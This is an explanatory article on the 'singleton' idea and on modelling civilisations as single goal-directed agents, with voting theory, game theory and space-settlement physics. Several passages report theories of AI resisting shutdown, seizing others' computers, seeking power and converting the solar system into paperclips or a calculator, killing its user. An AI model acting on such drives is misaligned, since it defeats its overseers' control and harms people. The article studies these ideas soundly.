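# The singleton assumption: modelling a civilisation as one superintelligent agent with a simple goal

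## What is a singleton, and what does the simplified model assume?

In writing about the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, borrowing it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. No singleton exists today, because none of the world's nearly two hundred states can command all the rest. Still, people who think about space settlement, alien civilisations and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use the concept.

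Many of these writers go further and model an entire civilisation as one superintelligence that controls all the civilisation's resources and pursues one simple goal. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. This model adds a lot to his definition of a singleton, which a world order can meet without having a simple goal or containing a superintelligence.

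### Bostrom's definition

The idea of a singleton began as an answer to a problem about evolution. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considered a future population of digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spend resources on "hobbies", his term for activities with no competitive benefit, would lose ground to minds that don't. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind any neighbouring society without such a tax. He argued that this protection might work only if there were just one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He called such an organisation a singleton.

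In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, Bostrom described two powers that a singleton would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both powers are capabilities and imply nothing about the singleton's goals.

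His examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it takes over the world. A friendly superintelligent machine could also be one, provided that nothing else was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans.

Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts the values together with everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense. This can work only if the shared values lead everyone to work toward the same outcome, such as a galaxy with as much happiness as possible. If each culture wanted to rule the galaxy itself, they would go to war despite holding the same value.

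The other example of a singleton without a ruler is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor one another well enough, an outsider may do better by joining than by holding out, and the code can spread to everyone. On Bostrom's account, the code is a singleton if it is also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across all of world society.

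World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one of many types of singleton. All of them can solve global coordination problems, in which each party, acting sensibly on its own, helps to bring about a result that all of them would rather avoid. An arms race is the usual example. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, created by the user Pablo, gives a looser test, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

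A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. It could contain many different independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents or their representatives could decide what the singleton as a whole does. Even a machine in supreme control might be almost invisible to the people living under it. Bostrom imagines one that guarantees security, performs a few other minimal tasks of government and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone. He warns against assuming that every singleton must share the vices of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement, though some would. At the other extreme, a singleton might wipe out the civilisation that gave rise to it, as Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong. The agency itself would then be the only inhabitant of the "world order".

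Some later authors use the word more narrowly. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, uses it for a centralised AI that has achieved global domination over all decision-making. This is one of Bostrom's cases, and probably the one most readers now think of first. Readers who start from it will find it natural to assume that all singletons are as single-minded as a machine, but the world republic and the moral code need not be.

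### How far away must a rival be?

Whether something is a singleton depends partly on its surroundings. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they are too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton, however completely it controlled the planet, if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

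Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe that leaves now can never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. The region it could eventually reach is called the reachable universe. In *Space races*, a technical report on fast settlement, Sandberg (2018) puts the radius of this region at about 4.7 billion parsecs (15 billion light-years) for travel at the speed of light, measured in today's distances, before further expansion. A probe that sets off at half the speed of light and never re-accelerates gets only about 4 billion light-years.

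Two civilisations that both start expanding today, from homes more than about 31 billion light-years apart, will therefore never meet, even at their edges, so each could be a singleton in the full sense. Closer neighbours could not, at least for now, but that can change, because on Sandberg's figures the expansion of space will cut separate clusters of galaxies off from one another in roughly a hundred billion years.

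The distance condition makes the term "singleton" awkward for models in which two civilisations meet. In a 2026 talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin describes a war between two powers that each control an entire galaxy, with the two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Each power acts as one player, but neither is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because each has an independent rival within reach. "Unified civilisation" is a safer name for a power that has settled its internal conflicts, whether or not it has outside rivals.

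Authors who borrow Bostrom's word often mean only this internal half. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on whether early alien civilisations might be lying dormant, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) treat whole civilisations as the actors and call them singletons because they can solve their internal coordination problems. The paper separately assumes that a civilisation's territory is secure against outsiders. It requires coordination to be very good, but not perfect.

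### Unity, simplicity and full control

The simplified model, or singleton assumption, treats a civilisation as one agent that has a simple utility function and controls all of the civilisation's resources, whether or not the civilisation really is such an agent. These three assumptions can fail separately.

*Unity* is the assumption that there is one decision-maker. Of the three assumptions, it is the closest to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Its opposite is a multipolar world, which has several top-level powers, none able to control the others.

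*Simplicity* is an assumption about goals. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities: it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, an option that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has expected utility

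p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The simplified model assumes that the agent's utility function is fixed, so that the agent wants the same thing throughout, and compact, so that a modeller can write it down. Not every utility function is this simple, since one could have a billion clauses or change after every election. A common choice for the model is resource-linear utility, under which twice the resources are worth twice as much, without limit.

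Linearity strongly affects how an agent treats risk. Suppose a civilisation holds one galaxy and can stake it on a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of two galaxies and a 40 per cent chance of none. If utility equals the number of galaxies, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 1 for declining, so the civilisation gambles. If utility is instead the square root of the number of galaxies, the civilisation still prefers more galaxies to fewer, but each additional galaxy adds less utility than the one before. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, so the civilisation declines. It would accept only if the chance of winning were above about 71 per cent.

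This matters because the usual argument about advanced civilisations supports only the weaker claim that more resources are better. Sandberg and colleagues argue that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilisation that wants happiness can use them to make happy minds, and one that wants knowledge can use them to compute. They write that for such goals, total value rises steadily with resources, possibly faster than proportionally. This is compatible with linear utility but does not establish it. They also describe goals that would break the pattern. If value lies in knowledge that a whole civilisation shares, distant galaxies that will eventually lose contact are worth much less. A civilisation might also be unsure of its values and hedge between several.

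*Full control* is the assumption that the agent can use everything its civilisation owns however it likes. Bostrom's second power is weaker, because a government that sets taxes and draws boundaries controls the major features of its domain while leaving most property in other hands. In Sandberg's settlement model, by contrast, the settlers divide their whole stock of matter between building probes and powering them, and no owner withholds any of it. He also assumes that nobody can profitably seize resources once a civilisation has claimed them, because a defender could destroy them first and leave the invader with a net loss. He notes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources.

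Most such models also hold technology constant by assuming technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. Sandberg takes this to mean that a mature civilisation can perform and automate every activity we observe in nature, including the free conversion of mass into energy. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a million years of technological development should be enough to reach maturity. This assumption is independent of the other three assumptions because it concerns only capability, and a mature civilisation could still be divided or have very complicated goals.

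### A republic and a paperclip machine

A world republic could be unified without having a simple goal. It might govern the Earth and every settlement beyond it, have no neighbours within reach, and command forces that nobody could resist. But its citizens would want security, parks, research, religious freedom and much else, most of it in limited amounts, and the mix would change from one election to the next.

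The republic may not even have a utility function. Suppose that three equal blocs of voters must choose between settling new galaxies, saving energy for the far future, and spending on the present population. The first bloc ranks them in that order. The second prefers saving, then spending, then settling. The third prefers spending, then settling, then saving. Two blocs out of three prefer settling to saving, two prefer saving to spending, and two prefer spending to settling. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because they form a cycle and each option would need a higher utility than itself. A constitution can still force a decision, for instance by fixing the order of the votes, and nobody will be able to overturn it. The republic therefore still has the two powers that make it a singleton under Bostrom's original definition, but it may not meet the looser test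 of behaving "roughly like a coherent agent".

The standard contrasting case is a machine built to make paperclips. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) describes it as an entity guided only by the number of paperclips produced, which could work out how to turn the entire solar system into paperclips if it were intelligent enough. In a similar example from Bostrom (2002), a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. If the paperclip machine has also overcome every rival, it satisfies all three assumptions. Its utility is the number of paperclips, which is linear in resources as long as each extra tonne of matter yields the same number of clips.

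Agents can also have simple goals without forming a singleton. If a paperclip machine and a staple machine of equal strength share a solar system, each has a goal that fits in a single line, but the world is multipolar. Some writers on AI explicitly separate simplicity from unity. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a singleton might arise, includes a separate premise that any intelligence which does not act as if it had a meaningful utility function is either irrelevant or a resource for an agent that does. This premise would be unnecessary if being a singleton already guaranteed a utility function.

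### The hypothesis and the modelling assumption

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not, partly because human societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales. The hypothesis sets no date. It would be confirmed if a singleton formed, and refuted if our descendants died out while still divided.

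The singleton assumption is a simplification, so it should be judged by whether it gives roughly the right answer to the question at hand. An astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit by treating the planet as a single point, because its actual size and shape hardly affect the result, but the same model would be useless for predicting the planet's weather. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity will always stay divided could still model it as one agent to estimate how far it might spread, if the rival powers would all expand as fast as they could anyway. Modellers also apply the assumption to aliens, which the singleton hypothesis does not cover.

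The singleton hypothesis could also be true while the modelling assumption is misleading. If our descendants form the world republic with its three quarrelling blocs, Bostrom's prediction will have come true, but a model that treats them as a maximiser of galaxies may still get their behaviour badly wrong. Evidence that the world is moving towards a single government gives little reason to expect that government to value a second galaxy exactly as much as the first.

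## Why is a civilisation easier to predict when it is modelled as one agent?

A modeller who treats a civilisation as one agent can predict what it will do from the actions open to it, the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes, and its utility function. The modeller calculates the expected utility of each action and predicts that the civilisation will choose the highest. Suppose that a civilisation can expand now, delay until it has better probes, or stay at home, and that its utility equals the number of galaxies it ends up with. Expanding now would certainly bring it 900 galaxies. Delaying would give it a 95 per cent chance of 1,000 galaxies and a 5 per cent chance of none, perhaps because a disaster strikes during the wait. Staying at home would leave it with one. The expected utilities are 950 for delaying, 900 for expanding now and 1 for staying, so the civilisation delays.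 If its chance of surviving the wait were below 90 per cent, it would expand now.

The modeller doesn't need to know the civilisation's history, constitution or leading personalities. Technological maturity makes prediction easier still, because the actions open to a mature civilisation depend mainly on physics, which we understand better than alien engineering.

If three factions share control of a civilisation, knowing exactly what each faction wants is not enough to predict what the civilisation will do. The factions might vote, bargain, fight or split up, and the modeller needs a separate theory for each of these.

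### A vote among three factions

Suppose the factions are equal in size and decide by majority vote. The expanders rank the options "expand, delay, stay", the delayers "delay, stay, expand", and the stayers "stay, expand, delay". A majority then prefers expanding to delaying, delaying to staying, and staying to expanding. As with the world republic's three blocs, these preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

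The outcome is hard to model because it depends on the order of the votes. If the factions first choose between expanding and delaying, expanding wins and then loses to staying. If they first choose between delaying and staying, delaying wins and then loses to expanding. If they first choose between staying and expanding, staying wins and then loses to delaying. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

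Knowing the agenda may not be enough to predict the outcome either. When the opening vote is between expanding and delaying, honest voting leads to staying, which the expanders like least. But if they vote for delay in the opening round, delay beats expansion and then beats staying. The civilisation then delays instead of staying, even though the preferences and rules are the same.

A single agent with circular preferences would have a reason to change them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on advanced AI, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro argues that competitors exploit such inconsistencies and that a self-improving machine would try to remove them, though this doesn't settle whether real agents end up with utility functions. He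 also remarks that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. This is the case with the three factions, since none of them has anything to correct in its own preferences.

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting some modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out. In plain words:

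- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are at least three options. A dictatorship meets every condition except the last. The singleton assumption in effect avoids the problem in the same way, by treating the civilisation as if one set of preferences always prevailed.

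Arrow's theorem allows some divided societies to avoid cycles. In the example, the cycle depends on the stayers preferring immediate expansion to delay, which is a slightly odd preference. If they ranked delay second, it would beat both other options, and a modeller could predict that outcome with some confidence. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting yields a stable winner whenever the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A society that disagrees only about how fast to expand may therefore be quite predictable. Disputes over several things at once are more likely to produce cycles.

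### When factions add up to one agent

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they ignore how strongly each person prefers one option to another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging result for agents whose choices between gambles reveal the strength of their preferences. Suppose that every faction maximises expected utility, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all the factions do. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

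U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

(apart from a constant, which makes no difference to any choice). The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each faction counts. Here is one set of utilities that fits the three rankings:

| | Expand | Delay | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Delayers | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Stayers | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, the civilisation delays. If the stayers count double, the totals become 1.8, 1.8 and 2.3, and it stays at home. Either way, an outsider can treat it as one agent with somewhat mixed tastes.

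The theorem does not specify the weights, which might reflect numbers, wealth or military strength. *Paths to singleton* gives the example of one AI conquering another that holds 30 per cent of their combined resources. To avoid a damaging fight, the winner might alter its goals so that it spends up to 30 per cent of the total on what the loser wanted. The two agents would then be one, with goals shaped by their relative strength.

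There is also an argument that factions should want to merge in this way. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about how a friendly AI should combine people's preferences, points out that any other method of combining them can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.) A civilisation with enough time to improve its institutions might try to avoid such choices.

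But Harsanyi assumed that the group already maximises expected utility, which the three voting factions fail to do. His theorem describes what a coherent civilisation would want, but gives no reason to think that the factions will become coherent. If the weights change at every election, the civilisation will have a new utility function each time.

The factions also need to agree about probabilities. Suppose two factions are considering an expedition to a distant planet. One hopes to find life there and is 90 per cent sure that it will. The other hopes to find the planet empty and is 90 per cent sure that it is. Each would gain 1 unit of utility if its hope came true and lose 1 if not, and each would also lose 0.1 by taking part. Both expect a net gain of 0.7, so both want to go. But if a planner adds up their utilities, one faction's gain cancels the other's loss whatever the expedition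 finds, leaving a total loss of 0.2. The planner would therefore reject an expedition that both factions want.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler review earlier proofs that no aggregation of this kind can satisfy the usual requirements of unanimity and non-dictatorship when beliefs differ. They propose a weaker unanimity condition, which applies only where the group's members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs. Treating a civilisation as one agent is therefore easier to justify if its members share their evidence and have similar views of the world.

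### Many players and many equilibria

Without an agreed set of weights, the modeller has to treat the factions as players in a game. The usual prediction is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy, but many games have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose two factions decide every year whether to race for unclaimed territory or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of benefit. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, racing is better for each faction whatever the other does. But suppose they expect to face this choice every year without end, and each will hold back until the other races, then race every year after that. Racing first brings 4 that year and 1 every year after, while holding back brings 3 every year. A faction that values next year's benefits at more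 than a third of this year's will hold back. Racing every year is also an equilibrium, since neither faction gains by stopping alone.

There are many equilibria in between. For example, both factions could hold back in even years, and only the stronger one could race in odd years. The stronger would then average 3.5 a year and the weaker 1.5. This is unfair, but the weaker faction would get only 1 a year from permanent racing, so it may accept the arrangement if it is patient enough.

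Under game theory's folk theorem, roughly, if players meet repeatedly with no known end and care enough about the future, almost any achievable pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Knowing what every player wants may therefore rule out very few outcomes. The modeller also needs to know the players' expectations, customs and history, which are hard to guess for a civilisation a million years from now.

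The problem grows when two civilisations meet. If each contains ten independent factions, and every faction chooses between cooperating and fighting, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of choices. Factions may also ally with foreign factions against others at home. If each civilisation is unified, there are only two players and four combinations.

Sandberg's Foresight Institute talk, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, uses this simplification to turn much of the problem into geometry. It models each civilisation as a sphere that grows at a speed set by its technology, and the borders depend on how common intelligent life is. Sandberg can then ask what might prevent war at a border, such as nearly equal technology or an advantage for defenders, without describing either side's internal politics. But modelling each civilisation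 as one agent doesn't guarantee a single prediction. The folk theorem applies to two players as well, so a model of bargaining between two civilisations still needs some reason to pick one equilibrium over another.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

So far we have assumed that the modeller knows what the agent wants, but nobody knows what an alien civilisation or our distant descendants would want. The approach would be of little use if every prediction required a full utility function. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate aims because those aims help achieve almost any goal.

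In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless something specifically counteracts these tendencies. His talk uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. It could also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to take other people's machines.

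*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes predicting a superintelligence from what its designers intended, from the motives of the human mind it was copied from, or from aims that would be useful for a wide range of goals. We can use only the last method for an alien civilisation whose origins we know nothing about. Bostrom lists survival, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources among these aims.

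Bostrom's argument about resources also applies to some goals that seem modest. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers to plan its affairs. One that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the superintelligence would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and the resources took little effort to get. He thinks they would take very little effort, because a single successful self-copying probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe.

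Impatience doesn't necessarily stop the expansion either. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and returns 10 units a century later, and the agent halves the value of a benefit for every century it has to wait. At launch, the return is worth 5 units, more than the probe uses. A launch in the distant future has a tiny value to the agent today, but the agent discounts the resources it would use by the same factor, so the launch is still worthwhile.

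If this is right, we can predict expansion without assuming that the agent's utility is linear in resources. An agent that values each additional galaxy less than the last may still take every galaxy it can reach, as long as taking each one uses almost none of its resources. Linearity matters much more for predicting which wars or gambles the agent would accept.

### How much does convergence predict?

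Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. He also imagines a superintelligence that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for which gathering resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. When he supposes that an agent's desires are random, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

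Bostrom would presumably answer that a mature civilisation would have to give up very little to acquire resources. But as Gallow points out, what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. A civilisation that valued untouched galaxies would lose something it cared about by settling them, however few resources the probes required.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection to arguments that AI will seize power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can want some power without wanting as much as it can get. Models in which civilisations settle everything within reach therefore rely on the civilisation having a simple goal as well as acting as one agent, since an agent with a single goal has no competing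 values to hold it back.

Tarsney (2025) gives a more favourable analysis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. But many positions can't be ranked this way unless we know more about the agent's goals.

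An example with ten possible outcomes, adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, shows why. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent and leave the rest at about 8 per cent each. If the agent is content with every outcome except one, it will rule that one out, which guarantees success. If it wants only one outcome, it will raise that outcome's probability to 25 per cent, since ruling out another outcome would give it only an 11 per cent chance. Neither option therefore gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

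Tarsney finds that this difficulty matters less for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would let them bring about nearly any outcome they liked. He expects convergence to be less informative about agents in a complex multipolar world, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options. Bostrom likewise warns that powerful rivals complicate his argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Unity therefore makes a civilisation easier to predict because it removes the need for a theory of internal conflict and puts the agent in the position where knowing its exact goal matters least.

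### Ends are easier to predict than means

Someone who knows only the rules of chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Anyone who could reliably predict the moves could play as well as the grandmaster. Similarly, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue the convergent aims, but thinks it may use plans that would never occur to us and may even exploit physical phenomena that we haven't discovered.

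Modellers can therefore predict a distant civilisation better from the limits it faces than from guesses about its plans. They can assume that its probes will go no faster than light without knowing how the engines work. Even an aim that seems generally useful, such as acquiring technology, may have exceptions that a model assuming perfect unity would leave out. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels or make its collapse more destructive.

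### States as single actors

Many theories of international relations have long made the same simplification, treating a state as a unitary actor with one set of preferences and one will. Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?* (2015) quotes the economist Anthony de Jasay on two ways to model a state. One treats the state as a machine and explains its movements by studying the people at the levers. The other merges the people with the machine and treats the state as a live institution with "a single hierarchy of ends".

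The best-known critique of treating a state as one agent is *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison. It concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the unitary view, the Soviet Union put them there for some purpose, such as defending Cuba or catching up with American missile strength. Allison thought this left out too much. Soviet crews built the missile sites without camouflage and in the same layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. This is hard to explain if a single agent was trying to keep the missiles secret, but it makes sense if organisations were following their usual routines.

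Allison's other alternative to the unitary view explained decisions as the result of bargaining among officials. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the sites, and the naval blockade he chose came out of their arguments. Near the end of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, which a model of Soviet leaders calculating their country's interests would not have predicted.

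Robert Putnam, another political scientist, showed in 1988 how divisions at home affect agreements abroad. In his "two-level games", leaders negotiate with each other while each also needs the consent of groups at home. Suppose two civilisations are dividing 100 star systems. The leaders of one would accept 40 or more, and the leaders of the other 45 or more, so the first civilisation could get anywhere from 40 to 55. If a faction in the first civilisation can veto anything below 50, its leaders can credibly hold out for at least that many. If the faction insists on 60, there will be no deal, even though both sets of leaders want one. Leaders may also make promises they can't keep, as Woodrow Wilson did when he negotiated the Treaty of Versailles, which the US Senate then rejected.

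Treating a group as one agent can still be useful for predicting its overall results. *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad* (Brehm and Gates, 2015) favours studying the individuals inside government agencies, because the mechanisms are then clearer and easier to verify. It grants that treating an agency as a whole can explain a lot about its cumulative performance, though it hides the agency's internal conflicts.

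These cases suggest that the simplification is most likely to fail where a few people can change the result, by setting the agenda, vetoing a treaty or firing a missile without orders. It should work better where all the main factions would choose the same action, or where the errors of particular groups average out. A superintelligence that ran its civilisation through obedient copies of itself might have far fewer of these problems than the governments of 1962 had. For a civilisation of independent factions, a forecast that it will eventually spread through its galaxy is more likely to be right than a forecast that none of its frontier commanders will start a war.

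## How does the settlement of space differ with and without a singleton?

A unified civilisation can settle space according to a single plan, while a divided one may end up in a race. Modellers can predict the outcome of a race by asking which settlers would get ahead, and the answer may depend little on what most settlers want.

### One launch for every reachable galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could send a probe to every galaxy within reach. They assume that humanity as a whole badly wants to do this and, as in Sandberg's settlement model, that people will eventually be able to copy and automate whatever happens in nature. Bacteria and acorns already build copies of themselves, so engineers should one day be able to build machines that do the same. Scale then becomes much less of an obstacle, because machines can build the machines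 that do the work.

Each probe carries a "replicator" weighing 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The replicator would land on a planet or asteroid in the target galaxy, build an industrial base from local materials and launch more probes to the galaxy's other stars. An acorn can weigh even less, a single gram, and still grow into a large structure that makes more acorns. As an upper limit, the paper also considers a 500-tonne replicator based on a detailed design from 1980.

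Most of a probe's launch mass is fuel for slowing down at the other end. The launchers stay at home, so the probe doesn't need fuel to speed up. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of rocket, each carrying a 30-gram replicator:

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
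| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The fastest probes travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light. At that speed a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy one, so 40 must be sent to each galaxy.

The times in the last column assume that the launchers get all the power from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors capture a third of this in useful form and the launchers waste half of what they receive, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts goes into moving probes. The fusion plan needs 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which takes 21,600 seconds to supply at that rate, or the six hours of the title.

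Building the swarm would take longer. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet and throw material into orbit. Half of this material becomes new collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury and speed up the mining. This growth is exponential, so even if each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

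Some of this engineering may prove harder than it looks. By the paper's own account, its assumptions about fission rockets are among its least conservative, and dust inside the Milky Way might force the probes to start from staging posts outside it. But the estimates leave a wide margin. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion launches would need 11,400 years of the swarm's output instead of six hours, which is still very short compared with the billions of years the longest journeys would take.

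Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation spread over a few star systems could power the launches many times over from small amounts of spare energy, even if it spent nearly everything else on entertainment. They don't expect anyone to divert a whole star's output to a single project. A single faction with a modest share of the civilisation's resources could therefore settle the reachable universe, even if the civilisation isn't unified. This also gives the other factions a reason to worry that a rival will do it first.

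### Trading probes for speed

A planner with a fixed stock of matter has to decide how much to make into probes and how much to use as fuel for launching them. Sandberg derives a simple rule for this. Let the stock have mass R, and let the planner make a fraction f of it into probes and convert the rest into energy with perfect efficiency. By Einstein's formula, the available energy is

(1 − f)Rc²

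where c is the speed of light. The probes have a total mass of fR. Accelerating them takes

(γ − 1)fRc²

where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. Setting the two energies equal gives

γ = 1/f

and, since v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), the probes' speed is

v = c√(1 − f²).

If the planner makes 60 per cent of the stock into probes, the probes travel at √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times the speed of light. Making only 30 per cent into probes halves their number and raises their speed to 0.95 times that of light. At 10 per cent, the planner has a sixth as many probes as at 60 per cent, and they travel at 0.995 times the speed of light. Each further gain in speed requires giving up a larger share of the remaining probes.

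The best choice depends on the planner's goal, so it can't be calculated until a goal is agreed. Sandberg shows that if the goal is to make the last arrival as early as possible, every probe should arrive at the same time, because energy used to get a nearby probe there early would be better used to speed up a distant one. If we ignore the expansion of space and assume the most distant probes travel at almost the speed of light, the planner would make about 27 per cent of the launch stock into probes. A planner who cared more about the nearest galaxies would divide the energy differently.

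### Would a unified civilisation wait?

After claiming its territory, a unified civilisation would have to decide when to use it. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it might wait for over a trillion years. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that lie dormant through hot summers. They offer it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe. Early civilisations may already have spread through much of space and become dormant.

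The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computation. A computer can in principle do most of its work without using up energy, but it has to correct occasional errors, which means erasing information. Under a principle discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is a constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of bits that a given amount of energy can erase.

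Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, this radiation cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years space will reach a final temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By these estimates, the Earth's mass alone could power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

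A civilisation that waits for space to cool may not get the full gain in computation. Sandberg and colleagues note that below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, quantum effects become the main source of errors, so further cooling might not help. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years. A civilisation that woke up then would still get about 300 million times as much computation as it could today, which is a good reason to wait.

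A civilisation might care about computation because computation may produce conscious minds. *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) compares doing twice as many computations to living twice as long. People who slept through the wait wouldn't experience it, so even fairly impatient people might accept it.

A plan to save energy for later works only if everyone accepts it, or at least cannot do otherwise. Suppose ten provinces share a store of energy and one starts using it early. The others may fear that nothing will be left when they wake, and start using it too, as in a bank run. This is why Sandberg and colleagues have to assume very good coordination. They also imagine automatic guardians that stay awake to stop both invaders and impatient members. If each province had its own secure store, one that started early would waste only its own share. But it might still be visible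 from Earth, and the plan would no longer explain why we see nobody if even one group were visible.

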